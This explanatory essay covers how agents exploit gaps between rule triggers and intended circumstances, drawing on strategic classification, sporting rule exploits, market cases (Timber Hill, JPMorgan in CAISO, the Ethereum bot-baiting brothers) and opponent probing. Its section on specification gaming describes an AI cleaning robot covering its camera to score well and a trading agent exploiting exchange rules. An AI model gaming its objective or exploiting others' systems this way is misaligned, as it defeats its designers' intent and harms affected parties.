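# How Reasoning Agents Exploit Gaps in Rule-Based Systems

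## What does it mean to trigger the wrong rule on purpose?

A rule-based system responds according to fixed rules of the form "if this condition holds, do that". Examples include a thermostat, a trading program, a school's admissions formula and the regulations of a football tournament. Such a system can respond only to what it observes, so an agent that understands the rules can arrange an observation that triggers a response meant for other circumstances, and profit from it, as day traders did with the pricing program of the brokerage Timber Hill. The system is still following its rules exactly when this happens.

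### Conditions, actions and precedence

Nilsson, in *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control*, describes a compact rule-based system for steering robots. The program is an ordered list of rules, each of which pairs a condition with an action. The robot's controller, the part that chooses actions from observations, goes down the list from the top, stops at the first condition that is true and carries out the action beside it. It keeps checking, so the action changes as soon as a different condition becomes the first true one. Nilsson's program for driving a robot to a given spot has three rules:

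1. If the robot is at the spot, do nothing.
2. If the robot is facing the spot, move forward.
3. In any case, rotate.

When several rules apply, the robot follows the one highest in the list. The last rule's condition is always true, so the rule serves as the default, acting only when the other two conditions fail. If it were at the top, the robot would turn forever. Other rule engines rank rules by how specific their conditions are or by how recently each one fired, but any system that can do only one thing at a time needs some ranking.

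Nilsson calls a list complete when at least one of its conditions is true in every possible situation. A complete list ensures that the robot always does something, but the action may not be sensible, because the default also covers situations the programmer never thought of.

If the list is complete, and each action normally brings about a condition higher in the list, the robot reaches its goal as long as its sensors and motors work. It also recovers from occasional mishaps, provided the environment doesn't interfere with its actions too often. That assumption is reasonable for walls and metal bars, but much less safe when somebody nearby gains from the robot's failure. Anyone who can move the target can keep the robot rotating for as long as they like, even though all three rules are working correctly.

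### The sign and the circumstance

Whoever writes a rule has a situation in mind, called the intended circumstance. The rule applies when an observable test, called the trigger condition, is met, and the writer hopes this test will identify the intended circumstance.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives an example of how a trigger condition can be met without the intended circumstance. The number of books in a household correlates strongly with a child's success at school, so a school could in theory use it to decide whom to admit. The intended circumstance is a promising pupil, and the trigger condition is a count of books. But books are fairly cheap, and parents who know about the count can fill an attic with books that nobody reads. The correlation was real, but it was measured among families who had no reason to buy books for show.

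If two different states of the world produce the same observation o, any system that responds only to o will give the same response, f(o), to both, even if its author wanted to tell them apart. The author can add a test, such as whether the books' spines are creased, but that is just one more observation, and parents can buy second-hand books. The extra test does change how hard it is to fake a convincing sign, and some signs are hard to fake because they are closely tied to what the rule is meant to detect. Hardt and colleagues give the example of spam that links to malware. The spammer could delete the link to get past a filter, but then the message would no longer serve its purpose.

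A gap is a situation in which a rule's trigger condition occurs without the intended circumstance or vice versa, two rules conflict, or no suitable rule exists. An exploiter is an agent that deliberately creates a gap because it gains from the system's response. A pupil who studies harder to pass an entrance test is not an exploiter, because studying improves the knowledge the test is meant to measure along with the score.

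### The exploiter's calculation

Suppose the system would respond to the present observation o with f(o). At a cost c the agent can turn o into another observation, o′. Let u measure how much a response is worth to the agent. The change pays when

u(f(o′)) − c > u(f(o)).

Hardt and colleagues build a two-player game on this comparison. Jury publishes a classifier, a rule that accepts or rejects each case. Contestant sees the classifier and may alter the case, at a cost, before Jury judges it. Contestant gets +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, so turning a rejection into an acceptance gains 2. Contestant's best response, the strategy that earns the most against Jury's, is to leave the case alone if it would already pass. Otherwise, Contestant makes the lowest-cost alteration that would pass, provided it costs less than 2. Jury succeeds only when its verdict is correct for the original,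 unaltered case.

The school in the example admits children from homes with at least 100 books. Suppose a place is worth £2,000 to the parents and a book costs £10. A family with 50 books can qualify by spending £500, and a family with none by spending £1,000. Both come out ahead, so every family that knows the rule gets in, and the book count now distinguishes families by whether they know the rule.

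Later work in this field uses the same calculation. In *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023), the agent chooses the alteration that maximises value minus cost, in a repeated game where the learner commits to a classifier at each step. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) still bases its definition of the problem on Jury and Contestant.

Two terms in the formula, f and c, are harder to determine in practice than on paper. The model assumes that Contestant knows f. Hardt and colleagues doubt that keeping a classifier secret changes this for long, since information leaks and outsiders can often work out the rule from its decisions. An exploiter who is unsure of f has to replace u(f(o′)) with an expected value. The other term, c, should include the chance of punishment by whoever enforces the rules. *When Sports Rules Go Awry* (Kendall and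 Lenten, 2016) describes how the Somerset cricket captain Brian Rose ended his side's innings after a single over in 1979 because a quick defeat would protect its place in the next round. He had checked with the governing board beforehand, and the laws allowed it. Eight days later, the board's disciplinary committee voted 17 to 1 to expel Somerset for bringing the game into disrepute.

### Four kinds of gap

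Kendall and Lenten's survey of sporting rules with unwanted consequences supplies an example of each kind.

- A false sign satisfies the trigger condition: a cyclist who has started badly falls off on purpose, because a fall earns a restart.
- Two rules conflict: a cricket captain whose side is ahead brings on a fast bowler in failing light, so that the rule on dangerous light overrides the rule that both sides bat their full allotment.
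- No rule covers the case: with one ball left, a captain sends every fielder to the boundary, because nothing in the regulations limits where fielders may stand.
- The system's memory or running average crosses a threshold: a team scores slowly to keep its opponent's average above that of a third team.

The evidence that the players acted on purpose is stronger in some cases than in others. The cyclist, Philip Hindes of Great Britain, told an interviewer at the 2012 Olympics that he had crashed deliberately and that the team had planned it. The British team later called this a misunderstanding, saying that English was not his first language. In the 2009 match between Sussex and Kent, Kent had just fallen behind the required scoring rate, and the umpires knew that the floodlights would not be available. A match report suggests that the Sussex captain understood what his change of bowler would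 do. The umpires took the players off for bad light, and Sussex won by two runs with nine overs unplayed. The intent is clearest in the 1979 case, where England's captain, Mike Brearley, openly ordered all his fielders, including the wicketkeeper, to the boundary when the West Indies needed three runs from the last ball.

The weakest case involves a running average. At the 1999 cricket World Cup, Australia needed 111 runs to beat the West Indies and spent 14.4 overs on the last 24. The tournament separated teams level on points by net run rate, an average over all their matches, and a slow defeat damaged the West Indies' rate less than a quick one. Kendall and Lenten estimate that the rate was 0.50 after the match and would have been roughly 0.38 if Australia had kept up its earlier pace. Australia had a motive to help the West Indies qualify instead of New Zealand, because qualifiers carried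 forward their points from matches against other qualifiers, and Australia had beaten the West Indies but lost to New Zealand. There is no proof that the captains cooperated. If the slow finish was planned, the plan failed, because New Zealand won quickly enough the next day to qualify anyway.

### Barbados v Grenada, 1994

A few minutes of a football match in the 1994 Caribbean Cup qualifying round show how a team can trigger the wrong rule on purpose. The opposing team worked out its best response while the first was still carrying out its plan.

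Barbados, Grenada and Puerto Rico each played the other two once, and only the group winner went through. The organisers did not allow draws, so a match level after 90 minutes went to extra time, in which the first goal (a "golden goal") ended the game and counted double. These Football Times' *The day scoring own goals was the only way to win* (2019) found no clear reason for the doubling and supposes that the organisers wanted to reward the winners of close matches.

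Puerto Rico beat Barbados 1–0. Grenada then beat Puerto Rico with a golden goal, which was recorded as a 2–0 win. Before the last match, Grenada had three points and a goal difference of +2, Puerto Rico had three points and −1, and Barbados had no points and −1. If Barbados beat Grenada, the two teams would be level on points. A one-goal win would leave Barbados with a goal difference of 0 and Grenada with +1, so Barbados had to win by at least two goals to finish ahead.

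| Result | Barbados | Grenada | Who qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grenada win | 0 points | 6 points | Grenada |
| Barbados win by one | 3 points, 0 | 3 points, +1 | Grenada |
| Barbados win by two | 3 points, +1 | 3 points, 0 | Barbados |

Puerto Rico could not finish first in any of these cases.

Barbados took the 2–0 lead it needed, but a goal in the 83rd minute made the score 2–1. Simon Gardiner's book *Sports Law*, which the fact-checking site Snopes quotes at length, describes it as an accidental own goal by a Barbadian defender; other accounts just credit Grenada. Barbados then attacked a packed defence for several minutes without scoring.

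In the 87th minute the defender Terry Sealey and the goalkeeper Horace Stoute passed the ball to each other in front of their own goal, and then Sealey hit it into the net. This made the score 2–2 and put the match on course for extra time, where a single goal would give Barbados the two-goal margin it needed.

In the calculation, o was 2–1 and o′ was 2–2. Suppose Barbados had a 10% chance of scoring in the remaining three minutes. Suppose that after an own goal it had an 80% chance of holding the score at 2–2 until the whistle, and then a 45% chance of scoring first in extra time. The own goal would raise its chance of success from 10% to 36%. These percentages are made up, but the own goal would still be the better choice if they were quite different. An own goal in the 84th minute would have left less time to try for an ordinary third goal and given Grenada longer to upset the plan, so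 it made sense to try the normal way first and to waste some time before shooting into its own net.

Grenada could now qualify by scoring in either net. Another goal would mean a 3–2 win, and an own goal would mean a 3–2 defeat, which was still enough to go through on goal difference. Only a draw put qualification at risk, so Grenada's players attacked both nets. The Barbadians split up to defend both, with Sealey standing beside the Grenada goalkeeper. The score stayed at 2–2, and four minutes into extra time Thorne scored for Barbados.

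Sources disagree on the match's score, date and venue. Most accounts give the score as 4–2, but RSSSF's results archive, *Shell Caribbean Cup 1994*, lists it as 3–2 and doubles the last goal only in the goals columns of the table. Kendall and Lenten place the match in St. George's on 25 January. RSSSF, however, has Grenada playing Puerto Rico that day and playing Barbados on the 27th, and both Gardiner and These Football Times put the match in Bridgetown.

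A match went to extra time if the score was level after 90 minutes. The rule was presumably meant for two teams that had both tried to win and could not be separated, but it depended only on the score. It decided five matches in that qualifying competition, and Kendall and Lenten single out only this one as a case where it backfired, because the rule could be exploited only when a team was leading by fewer goals than it needed. FIFA did not punish Barbados, which had pursued the best result available under the rules. The organisers dropped the double goal after the tournament.

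### Evasion, accident and specification gaming

Evading a rule means keeping it from applying. In the 1948 Olympic semi-final, the Swedish forward Gunnar Nordahl noticed that he had strayed offside and threw himself into the Danish goal, off the field of play, so that a Swedish goal would not be disallowed because of his position. He wanted to avoid triggering the offside rule, whereas Barbados wanted to trigger the extra-time rule. The two are hard to separate, since the inequality above covers both (no response is also a response), and a spammer who disguises a message could be doing either. Breaking a rule and accepting the penalty is easier to distinguish. When Luis Suárez of Uruguay used his hand to stop a shot that would certainly have scored for Ghana at the 2010 World Cup, the referee sent him off and gave a penalty kick, which is the response the rule's writers intended for that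 act.

A malfunction is a failure to follow the rules. At the end of the 2007 cricket World Cup final, for example, the umpires mistakenly made the teams play three more overs in near darkness after Australia had already won, and later apologised. A gap in the rules can also affect a match without anyone triggering it on purpose. In the 1992 World Cup semi-final, South Africa needed 22 runs from 13 balls when rain stopped play for 12 minutes, and the rule for adjusting targets left them needing 21 from one ball. England benefited greatly from the rule but did not cause the rain that triggered it.

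In specification gaming, an AI system satisfies the letter of its own objective but not its designer's intent. A cleaning robot that scores points for how little dirt its camera registers could earn full marks by covering the lens. Here too, an observable test no longer tracks the condition it was meant to indicate. But the faulty rule is the agent's own goal, whereas an exploiter already has a goal and finds the fault in someone else's system. Fixing the rule therefore has a different effect in each case. After the organisers scrapped the double goal, Barbados still wanted to qualify but had to do so by scoring in its opponent's goal. Correcting the robot's objective would change what the robot pursues. One agent can do both at once. A trading agent told to maximise profit might exploit a gap in an exchange's rules, and it would also be gaming its specification if its designer would have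 objected.

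## How have traders profited from the rules of automated markets?

An automated market applies the same rules all day, so a trader who finds a gap can use it repeatedly until somebody notices. Two Norwegian day traders did this for months against a pricing program, and JPMorgan did it for more than 350 days against the software of two American electricity markets. Two American brothers took about $25 million from trading bots in 12 seconds. In each case, a court or regulator had to decide whether the trading was skill or manipulation, and their decisions differed.

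### Timber Hill's pricing program

Timber Hill specialised in automated trading, and its program acted as a market maker on the Oslo stock exchange, offering both to buy and to sell certain shares throughout the day. Timber Hill hoped to earn the spread, the difference between the program's lower buying price and its higher selling price. According to Norges Høyesterett's *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), the judgment of Norway's Supreme Court, the program raised both prices when somebody bought shares from it and lowered both when somebody sold shares to it. It did so however many shares changed hands, even if the buyer took only part of what was on offer.

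The program was triggered by a trade, but it was presumably meant to respond to a change in what other traders thought the shares were worth. A buyer who takes every share offered at the best price may well believe that the price is too low, and a market maker who keeps selling at that price could lose money. A purchase of a few shares is much weaker evidence that the buyer believes this, but the program responded to it in the same way.

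Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, whose names appear in the press reports of Finextra but not in the judgment, each discovered the rule by watching orders and trades. They did not know each other. Both saw that the prices moved automatically whatever the size of the trade, guessed that a computer was setting them, and arrived at the same way of trading:

1. Buy a fairly large number of shares at the program's normal selling price.
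2. Buy small numbers of shares, one purchase after another, so that the program raises its prices each time.
3. Once the program's buying price is high enough, sell all the shares back to it, in several trades if necessary.

In an example with invented numbers, the program first offers to buy at 100 kroner and sell at 101, then moves both prices by half a krone after every trade.

| Trader's action | Price per share | Money paid or received | Program's new prices (buy / sell) |
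|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 2,000 shares | 101 | −202,000 | 100.50 / 101.50 |
| Buy 100 shares, six times | 101.50, rising to 104 | −61,650 | 103.50 / 104.50 |
| Sell 1,300 shares | 103.50 | +134,550 | 103 / 104 |
| Sell 1,300 shares | 103 | +133,900 | 102.50 / 103.50 |

The trader makes 4,800 kroner before brokerage fees. The profit is possible because a purchase of 100 shares moves the price as far as a purchase of 2,000. The trader can buy most of the shares in one trade, push the price up with six small purchases, and sell everything in two trades. If the price moved in proportion to the number of shares, the six small purchases would have little effect.

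The method also worked in reverse, with a large sale, several small sales and a repurchase at a lower price. Another buyer or seller could upset the price, so the traders chose thinly traded shares in the companies Hafslund, Wilh. Wilhelmsen and Odfjell. They usually had to finish each round within minutes, and they still sometimes lost money.

Prosecutors charged one trader with 42 rounds between 21 November 2007 and 31 March 2008, which brought in 243,000 kroner before fees. They charged the other with 30 rounds between 9 January and 14 March 2008, which brought in 156,442 kroner. Each trader averaged between 5,000 and 6,000 kroner a round. The exchange's surveillance system raised automatic alarms several times, and on 14 March the price of one Odfjell share swung so much that the head of surveillance halted trading. Timber Hill had been changing its prices after every trade, regardless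 of volume, and later stopped doing so.

### The Norwegian courts disagree

In October 2010 the Oslo district court convicted both men of market manipulation. It gave them suspended prison sentences of 120 and 90 days and confiscated 165,000 and 105,000 kroner, about two-thirds of what each had made before fees. Many Norwegians took the traders' side, and Finextra reported widespread support for their "victory" over the machines. An appeal court acquitted them in October 2011. The prosecutors appealed, and on 2 May 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal by three votes to two.

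The prosecution argued that the trades sent a false signal. Somebody who buys shares normally appears to want them, but these traders were buying only to make the program raise its price. The defence replied that the traders had given nobody false information and lacked the money to dominate the market. It added that they had benefited the market by helping to remove an inefficient participant.

All five judges accepted that Larsen and Veiby's trades fit the statute's definition of manipulation, which covers both misleading signals about supply or demand and artificial prices. Judge Webster, writing for the majority, pointed out that ordinary speculators try to profit from price swings, whereas these two created the swings themselves. But the definition also covers some everyday trading. An investor who splits a big order into small ones to avoid driving up the price, for example, hides the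 real demand for a share. The court therefore recognised an unwritten exception for conduct that the legislators had not meant to punish, and the judges split over whether it protected the two traders.

The majority decided, with some doubt, that it did. The court's expert witnesses and some market participants regarded the method as generally acceptable. The trades were real, made openly, and small. The experts thought that other participants had not taken them as a sign that the shares were worth more, because the traders mostly bought less than the full amount on offer. Webster added that a firm might sensibly choose a simple program that sometimes loses to clever opponents if a better one would cost more than the losses, but she did not find that Timber Hill had done so.

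Judge Tønder, in dissent, disagreed that the traders had only beaten a bad opponent. He reasoned that a human who priced shares this way would soon notice the losses and stop, but the program would continue until the people responsible for it found the fault. Meanwhile, the traders created artificial prices for months. He thought they should have reported the weakness to the financial regulator and asked whether they could keep using it. He also doubted that only Timber Hill was affected, because the head of derivatives at the bank DnB NOR had contacted the exchange several times, and price swings in one of the shares affected the bank's products.

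Tønder points out a real difference between a person and a fixed program, but it doesn't settle who should bear the cost of the program's mistakes. Timber Hill could watch its losses and change the rule, as it eventually did. The argument that the trades harmed other traders is harder to answer, and the majority's answer relied heavily on the trades being small.

### JPMorgan and the electricity markets

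JPMorgan profited from the interaction between two rules, one for choosing power plants and one for paying them. CAISO, the organisation that runs California's electricity grid, holds an auction each day for the next day's power. Plant owners submit their prices, and CAISO uses software to choose which plants will run. The owner of a chosen plant normally receives the market price. If that is less than the owner's price, CAISO adds a "make-whole" payment. For example, an owner who asked for $50 per megawatt-hour when the market price was $30 would receive an extra $20 per megawatt-hour.

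A plant qualified for this payment if CAISO had chosen it and the market price had fallen short of its bid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) describes the payment as intended for an owner who had offered a plant in good faith, hoping to make money at market prices.

JPMorgan's energy-trading subsidiary controlled some old gas plants in southern California that were expensive to run. Two of them, at Huntington Beach, seldom ran between January and August 2010 and lost money. In September the traders began to bid differently:

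1. For the lowest output at which a plant could run reliably, they asked for twice its estimated cost, the most that the rules allowed. At one plant this came to $8,199 for the first 91 megawatt-hours, or about $90 each, when market prices averaged $30 to $35.
2. For any energy above that minimum they bid −$30, the lowest price allowed. This was an offer to pay CAISO $30 for every megawatt-hour it took.
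3. The negative bids brought down the plant's average price, so the software often chose it. If the plant had offered another 109 megawatt-hours, for example, the average over all 200 would have been about $25.
4. CAISO held a second auction on the day itself, in which a plant could buy back energy it had already sold. JPMorgan's bids there were slightly above market prices, and the software often cut the plant back to its minimum output.
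5. CAISO then owed the plant its full asking price of $90 for the minimum output. Because the plant had dropped to that level, one factor in the compensation formula became zero, and JPMorgan received market revenue for the same energy as well.

The plant was chosen because it offered cheap energy, but in most cases it never had to produce that energy. On 22 September 2010, one plant earned $71,962 at market prices and spent $106,567 on gas and other running costs, a loss of $34,605. A make-whole payment of $159,987 turned this into a profit of $125,382. From September to March, the two plants lost $7.6 million at market prices and received $34.6 million in make-whole payments, which left a profit of $27 million before rent. In an internal spreadsheet, JPMorgan projected that the method could bring in between $1.5 billion and $2 billion by 2018 if the bank used it at all its Californian plants.

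The traders learned how the software behaved by testing strategies and reading CAISO's daily reports, which showed whether CAISO had chosen their plants, for how much energy and at what price. FERC found that JPMorgan could usually predict these decisions after a test. JPMorgan tried 12 strategies in California and the Midwest, and some of them failed. In February 2011 it alternated low and high bids from hour to hour in the Midwestern market. The software blocked the compensation it hoped for, and it lost $139,000 in a day. Another time, a human operator stepped in and prevented a payment of about $2.5 million for power that would have taken $123,000 of gas to generate.

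One of the more successful strategies worked because CAISO's software planned only one day at a time. Between April and June 2011, JPMorgan bid −$30 per megawatt-hour for the last hours before midnight, and the software scheduled JPMorgan's plants to produce a lot of power. The next day, the bank asked for $999 per megawatt-hour from midnight to 2 a.m. A power plant cannot reduce its output instantly, and another rule required the software to respect this limit. CAISO therefore had to keep buying power at $999 while the plants slowed down, when the market price was about $12.

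Correcting one formula did not stop the traders for long. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Grants CAISO's Request for Declaratory Order* (2013), CAISO used the faulty compensation formula from April 2009 until a correction took effect on 25 March 2011. JPMorgan began the midnight strategy in April 2011. The two grid operators requested five rule changes in 2011 and 2012 because of its bids, and asked for four of them to apply from the day of the request so that nobody could use the gap while the regulator considered the change. JPMorgan started 10 of the 12 strategies while investigators were examining its conduct.

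In July 2013 the company agreed to pay a $285 million penalty and give up $125 million in profits. It admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied breaking the law, and because it settled, no court tested the regulator's reasoning. FERC identified one clear breach of the Midwestern market's rules: JPMorgan had stated that a plant needed to run for at least 20 hours at a stretch, when the true minimum was four. But FERC's case did not depend on that breach, because it concluded that the bids "falsely appeared economic" to the software and that conduct could be fraudulent even if it broke no specific market rule.

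### The brothers who baited trading bots

Ethereum is a public ledger of digital currency transactions, shared by a large network of computers. New transactions wait in a public queue. Computers called validators take turns publishing the next batch, or block. Some traders run "sandwich" bots that watch the queue for large purchases. When a bot finds one, it buys the same currency just before the purchase and sells just after, once the purchase has driven up the price. The bot's buying makes the original buyer pay more.

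A sandwich is profitable only if the transactions happen in the right order. The bot therefore sends them as a bundle that is supposed to take effect in that order or not at all, as the head of a blockchain company explained in CoinDesk's *How 2 Brothers Allegedly Cheated a Noxious-But-Accepted Ethereum Practice for $25M* (2024). An intermediary called a relay also keeps a proposed block secret until the validator signs a commitment to it. This left two rules to exploit. The bot bought whenever it saw a suitable purchase waiting, on the assumption that the purchase would go through. The relay revealed a block whenever it received a signature, on the assumption that the validator had committed to that block.

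US prosecutors said that Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, two graduates of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began planning in late 2022. The brothers found a weakness in the software that handled the blocks, set up 16 validators and picked out three bots that lacked certain safety checks. BTC-ECHO's *Ethereum* and UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in alleged $25 million Ethereum fraud case* (2026) describe what they did in April 2023:

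1. When the turn of one of their validators came, they placed eight bait purchases in the public queue.
2. The bots prepared to buy ahead of them, and a relay called Ultrasound offered the validator a block that contained these trades.
3. The validator signed the block's header with two important fields set to zero, which made the block invalid. The relay didn't check the fields and revealed the contents.
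4. The network rejected the invalid block, so the brothers were able to publish one of their own. They kept the bots' purchases in it but replaced the bait purchases with large sales of the same currencies.

The bots bought as planned and drove up the prices, and the brothers sold to them at the top. This left the bots with nearly worthless tokens and the brothers with about $25 million. Ethereum's rules do penalise a validator for signing two blocks in one turn, but the penalty was tiny compared with the gain. It was about one ether, which Protos' *$25 million Ethereum MEV exploit puts ‘Code Is Law’ on trial* values at $1,800 at the time.

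Relays have since tightened their checks, and some services now send transactions straight to the people who assemble blocks, so bots cannot see them in the public queue. BTC-ECHO points out that users of these services have to trust a few private companies, and that transactions in the public queue are still exposed.

### Is exploiting code fraud?

The government charged the brothers with wire fraud, which under US law requires a material misrepresentation, a false statement that matters to its recipient. LexisNexis reported that a prosecutor at the October 2025 trial called the scheme a "high-speed bait-and-switch". The government argued that the brothers deceived the bots with the bait transactions and the relay with the invalid signature. Another prosecutor conceded that no law dealt specifically with blockchain fraud but told the jury, according to ForkLog, that people may not lie for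 personal gain on Ethereum any more than over the telephone. As evidence that the brothers knew they were doing wrong, the government cited, among other things, the route they used to move the money and an online search for "how to wash crypto".

Unchained's *Mistrial Declared After MEV Brothers Accused of $25 Million Exploit* reports that the defence compared the scheme to stealing a base in baseball. The brothers' lawyers argued that Ethereum has no central authority and relies on economic incentives to guide its users, so if those incentives fail, the fault is in the system. DL News' *Court dispatch* reports that, at a later hearing, a defence lawyer said the bait transactions came with no promise about the order in which they would appear. DeFi Education Fund (2025), an advocacy group for decentralised finance, told the court that the government was using a prosecution to impose new rules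 retroactively.

The jurors repeatedly asked for definitions of words such as "misleading". After three days they could not agree, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025) reported. On 16 November 2026 she acquitted both brothers, ruling that the government had failed to prove a material misrepresentation.

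Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026), a law firm's analysis, sets out Clarke's reasoning. Someone who puts a purchase in the public queue does not promise a sandwich bot that the purchase will go into the bot's bundle. The government had also not shown that a validator's signature was a promise to publish a valid block, because it could equally have been a commitment either to publish the block or to pay the penalty, which the brothers' validator paid. Clarke also noted that the relay never read the two false fields, so they could not have influenced what it did.

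By Clarke's reasoning, a relay that did not check the false fields could not be deceived by them, while one that did check would have refused to reveal the block. An operator whose software checks less therefore has a harder time showing that anyone lied to it. That may encourage operators to write better checks, but it also makes the acquittal weak evidence of whether the brothers behaved acceptably. Protos' *Code is Law* notes that Clarke did not rule on whether their conduct was moral or whether it broke a law the government had not charged them under.

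### Skill and manipulation

In all three cases, an action triggered a response worth much more than the action cost. Buying a hundred shares moved Timber Hill's prices as much as buying thousands, JPMorgan's plants were chosen for energy they mostly did not have to produce, and only a $1,800 penalty backed a signature that protected $25 million. The exploiters could do this without altering anyone else's software, because they could learn what it would do next by watching it or trading with it.

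The outcomes depended on what each law required, not on how much the traders made. Larsen and Veiby made about 400,000 kroner between them and won by a single vote, while the Peraire-Bueno brothers made about $25 million and were acquitted outright. Norway's law covered misleading signals to the market, and the majority thought that human traders had hardly been misled. For FERC, it was enough that bids gave a false appearance to software. Wire fraud required a false statement, and Clarke found none.

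Clarke contrasted the brothers' conduct with spoofing, in which a trader creates a false impression of supply or demand by placing orders he intends to cancel. Regulated exchanges prohibit this, so a trader who places an order there implies that he means it. Ethereum had no terms of use that bound the brothers in the same way. JPMorgan's −$30 bids look closer to spoofing, because the company offered energy that it generally expected to buy back, in a market whose regulator had broad powers against manipulation.

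Judging by these decisions, a trader who predicts a program's response and openly makes real trades against it has a fair chance of being treated as skilful. The chance is smaller if the trades create a false impression and a regulator has authority to punish that, or if they harm other people in the market. A large firm that copied Larsen and Veiby could take little reassurance from the Norwegian ruling, since the majority had doubts about acquitting them and did so partly because they were too small to do much damage.

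## How does extrapolating behaviour differ from understanding the process behind it?

Larsen and Veiby worked out from Timber Hill's prices alone that the size of a trade made no difference to its program. Someone who noticed only that large purchases pushed the price up could have predicted the effect of the next large purchase just as well, but would have had no reason to try a small one.

Behavioural extrapolation means predicting what a system will do by continuing patterns in what it has done. A process model represents the procedure that produces the behaviour, so it also predicts behaviour in cases nobody has seen. The two methods can make the same predictions for every case observed so far but different ones for a new case. *A Survey on Opponent Modeling in Adversarial Domains* (Nashed and Zilberstein, 2022) defines opponent modelling as using prior knowledge and observations to predict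 an opponent's behaviour, which covers both methods.

### An opponent that walks out

Suppose a computer program plays rock-paper-scissors for one point a round, and follows four rules:

1. Start with rock.
2. After a win or a tie, repeat the same move.
3. After a loss, shift to the next move in the order rock, paper, scissors, and then back to rock.
4. After ten losses with no win among them, leave for good.

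The first three rules make up a strategy called "win-stay, lose-shift". Blum and Dutz (2024) include it among several predictable opponents in *Winning Without Observing Payoffs*, and cite an experiment in which people playing rock-paper-scissors tended to play roughly this way. The fourth rule was added for this example.

Ruth has watched the program lose a few rounds to somebody else, playing rock, paper, scissors, rock, paper. She concludes that it repeats the same three moves in order. When her turn comes, she plays paper, scissors and rock in rotation and wins ten rounds in a row. She expects the program to play paper next, but it leaves the game, and she finishes with 10 points.

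Tom has read the four rules. He plays exactly as Ruth did for nine rounds and then loses the tenth on purpose.

| Round | Program plays | Tom plays | Result for Tom | Program's count of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | scissors | rock | win | 9 |
| 10 | rock | scissors | loss | 0 |
| 11 | rock | paper | win | 1 |
| 12 | paper | scissors | win | 2 |

If Tom loses every tenth round and wins the rest, he has 90 wins and 10 losses after 100 rounds, a net 80 points. If he knew that the game would stop at round 100, he could win that round too and net 82. If a tie cleared the count of losses, he could tie every tenth round instead and net 90.

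Ruth and Tom both correctly predicted the program's move in each of the first ten rounds. Each win gave Ruth more evidence for her pattern but brought the program closer to abandoning it. An onlooker judging one round at a time would think Tom had blundered in the tenth. Nashed and Zilberstein point out that exploiting a weakness at once may not be the best long-run response, though most of the work they survey either assumes an immediate response or doesn't discuss the matter.

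### What a probe adds

At least three programs could have produced the moves Ruth saw. One plays the moves in a fixed cycle and ignores the results. Another is win-stay, lose-shift. A third copies the other player's last move. As long as the other player keeps winning, the copying program also cycles, because paper beats rock, scissors beat paper and rock beats scissors. Watching more rounds that the program lost would not show Ruth which of the three she was facing.

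A probe is an action taken to make a system reveal how it responds. Here, losing a single round on purpose is enough:

| Program | Next move after its rock loses to paper | Next move after its rock beats scissors |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cycle | paper | paper |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | paper | rock |
| Copies the last move | paper | scissors |

Probing leaves Ruth two points worse off, because she loses a round she could have won. Active probing also helps some investigators more than others. In *RevengeBench*, Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026) had language models reconstruct hidden game programs. Active probing improved the result in 16 of 20 pairings of model and game, mostly for the stronger models.

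Some probes use up the opportunity they were meant to reveal. To tell a program that leaves after ten losses from one that never leaves, Ruth has to beat it ten times in a row, and if it leaves, her game is over. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Automata, experiments with* separates simple experiments, which feed one sequence of inputs to one machine, from multiple experiments, which need several copies of the machine or a way to reset it. With a second copy, Ruth could sacrifice one game to find the limit and collect her 80 points in the next. JPMorgan had repeated chances because the electricity markets held a new auction every day, while Barbados had only one match.

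There are also pairs of programs that no probe can tell apart. Blum and Dutz give an example in which the player sees the opponent's moves but never learns who won. One opponent plays rock-paper-scissors under the normal rules and always chooses the move that beats the player's last one. The other plays a version in which every win and loss is reversed, and always chooses the move that loses to the player's last one. Both therefore make identical moves. The player could easily beat either opponent if they knew which it was, but a reply that wins against one loses against the other, so the player cannot guarantee an average score above zero. Seeing the result of one round that wasn't a draw would be enough to identify the opponent.

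They also describe a game with six moves in which a player is slightly mistaken about which moves beat which. The player correctly predicts the opponent's move in every round and expects to win each time, but instead ties one round, loses the next two, and repeats this cycle indefinitely. Because the predictions are always correct, nothing the player can see reveals the mistake.

Other differences between programs can stay hidden without hurting an exploiter's plan. The program that leaves could count its losses up from zero or down from ten. Tom couldn't tell which from its play, but his plan would work equally well either way.

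### Moore's experiments and the combination lock

The mathematician Edward Moore addressed the general question in his 1956 paper *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*. A sequential machine has a finite number of internal states. Its output depends on its current state, and each input can change that state. Moore imagined an experimenter who could feed inputs to such a machine and record its outputs but could not look inside. He proved that for any finite experiment, other machines with different behaviour would have given exactly the same results.

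Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, point out that if the longest test contains N inputs, a machine could behave as expected for the first N inputs and differently from then on. Encyclopedia of Mathematics accordingly states that no algorithm can identify every finite state machine when the number of states is unknown, although a large part of them can be identified.

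A limit on the number of states makes a complete test possible, but the test may be far too long to run. Its length grows exponentially with the number of states the machine might have beyond those the tester expects, and Vaandrager and Melse note that adding one yes-or-no variable to a program can double its states. Without its fourth rule, the rock-paper-scissors program has three states, one for each move it might play next. With the rule, it has 31, one for each combination of next move and loss count from zero to nine, plus one state in which the program is gone. A tester who expected three states and wanted a guarantee against 28 more would have to use the standard methods to try every sequence of about 28 moves, or roughly 23 trillion sequences. Proving that no such rule exists is much harder than finding one by chance. Ruth found the fourth rule in ten rounds without looking for it,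 because a player who wins a lot runs into it.

Vaandrager and Melse suggest the more practical assumption that every hidden state lies within a few inputs of a state the tester already knows how to reach. They show that two established testing methods catch every fault under this assumption, including faults in machines with far more states than the methods were designed for. The assumption is reasonable for accidental bugs but much less safe when somebody has deliberately put the state out of reach, as the maker of a lock does.

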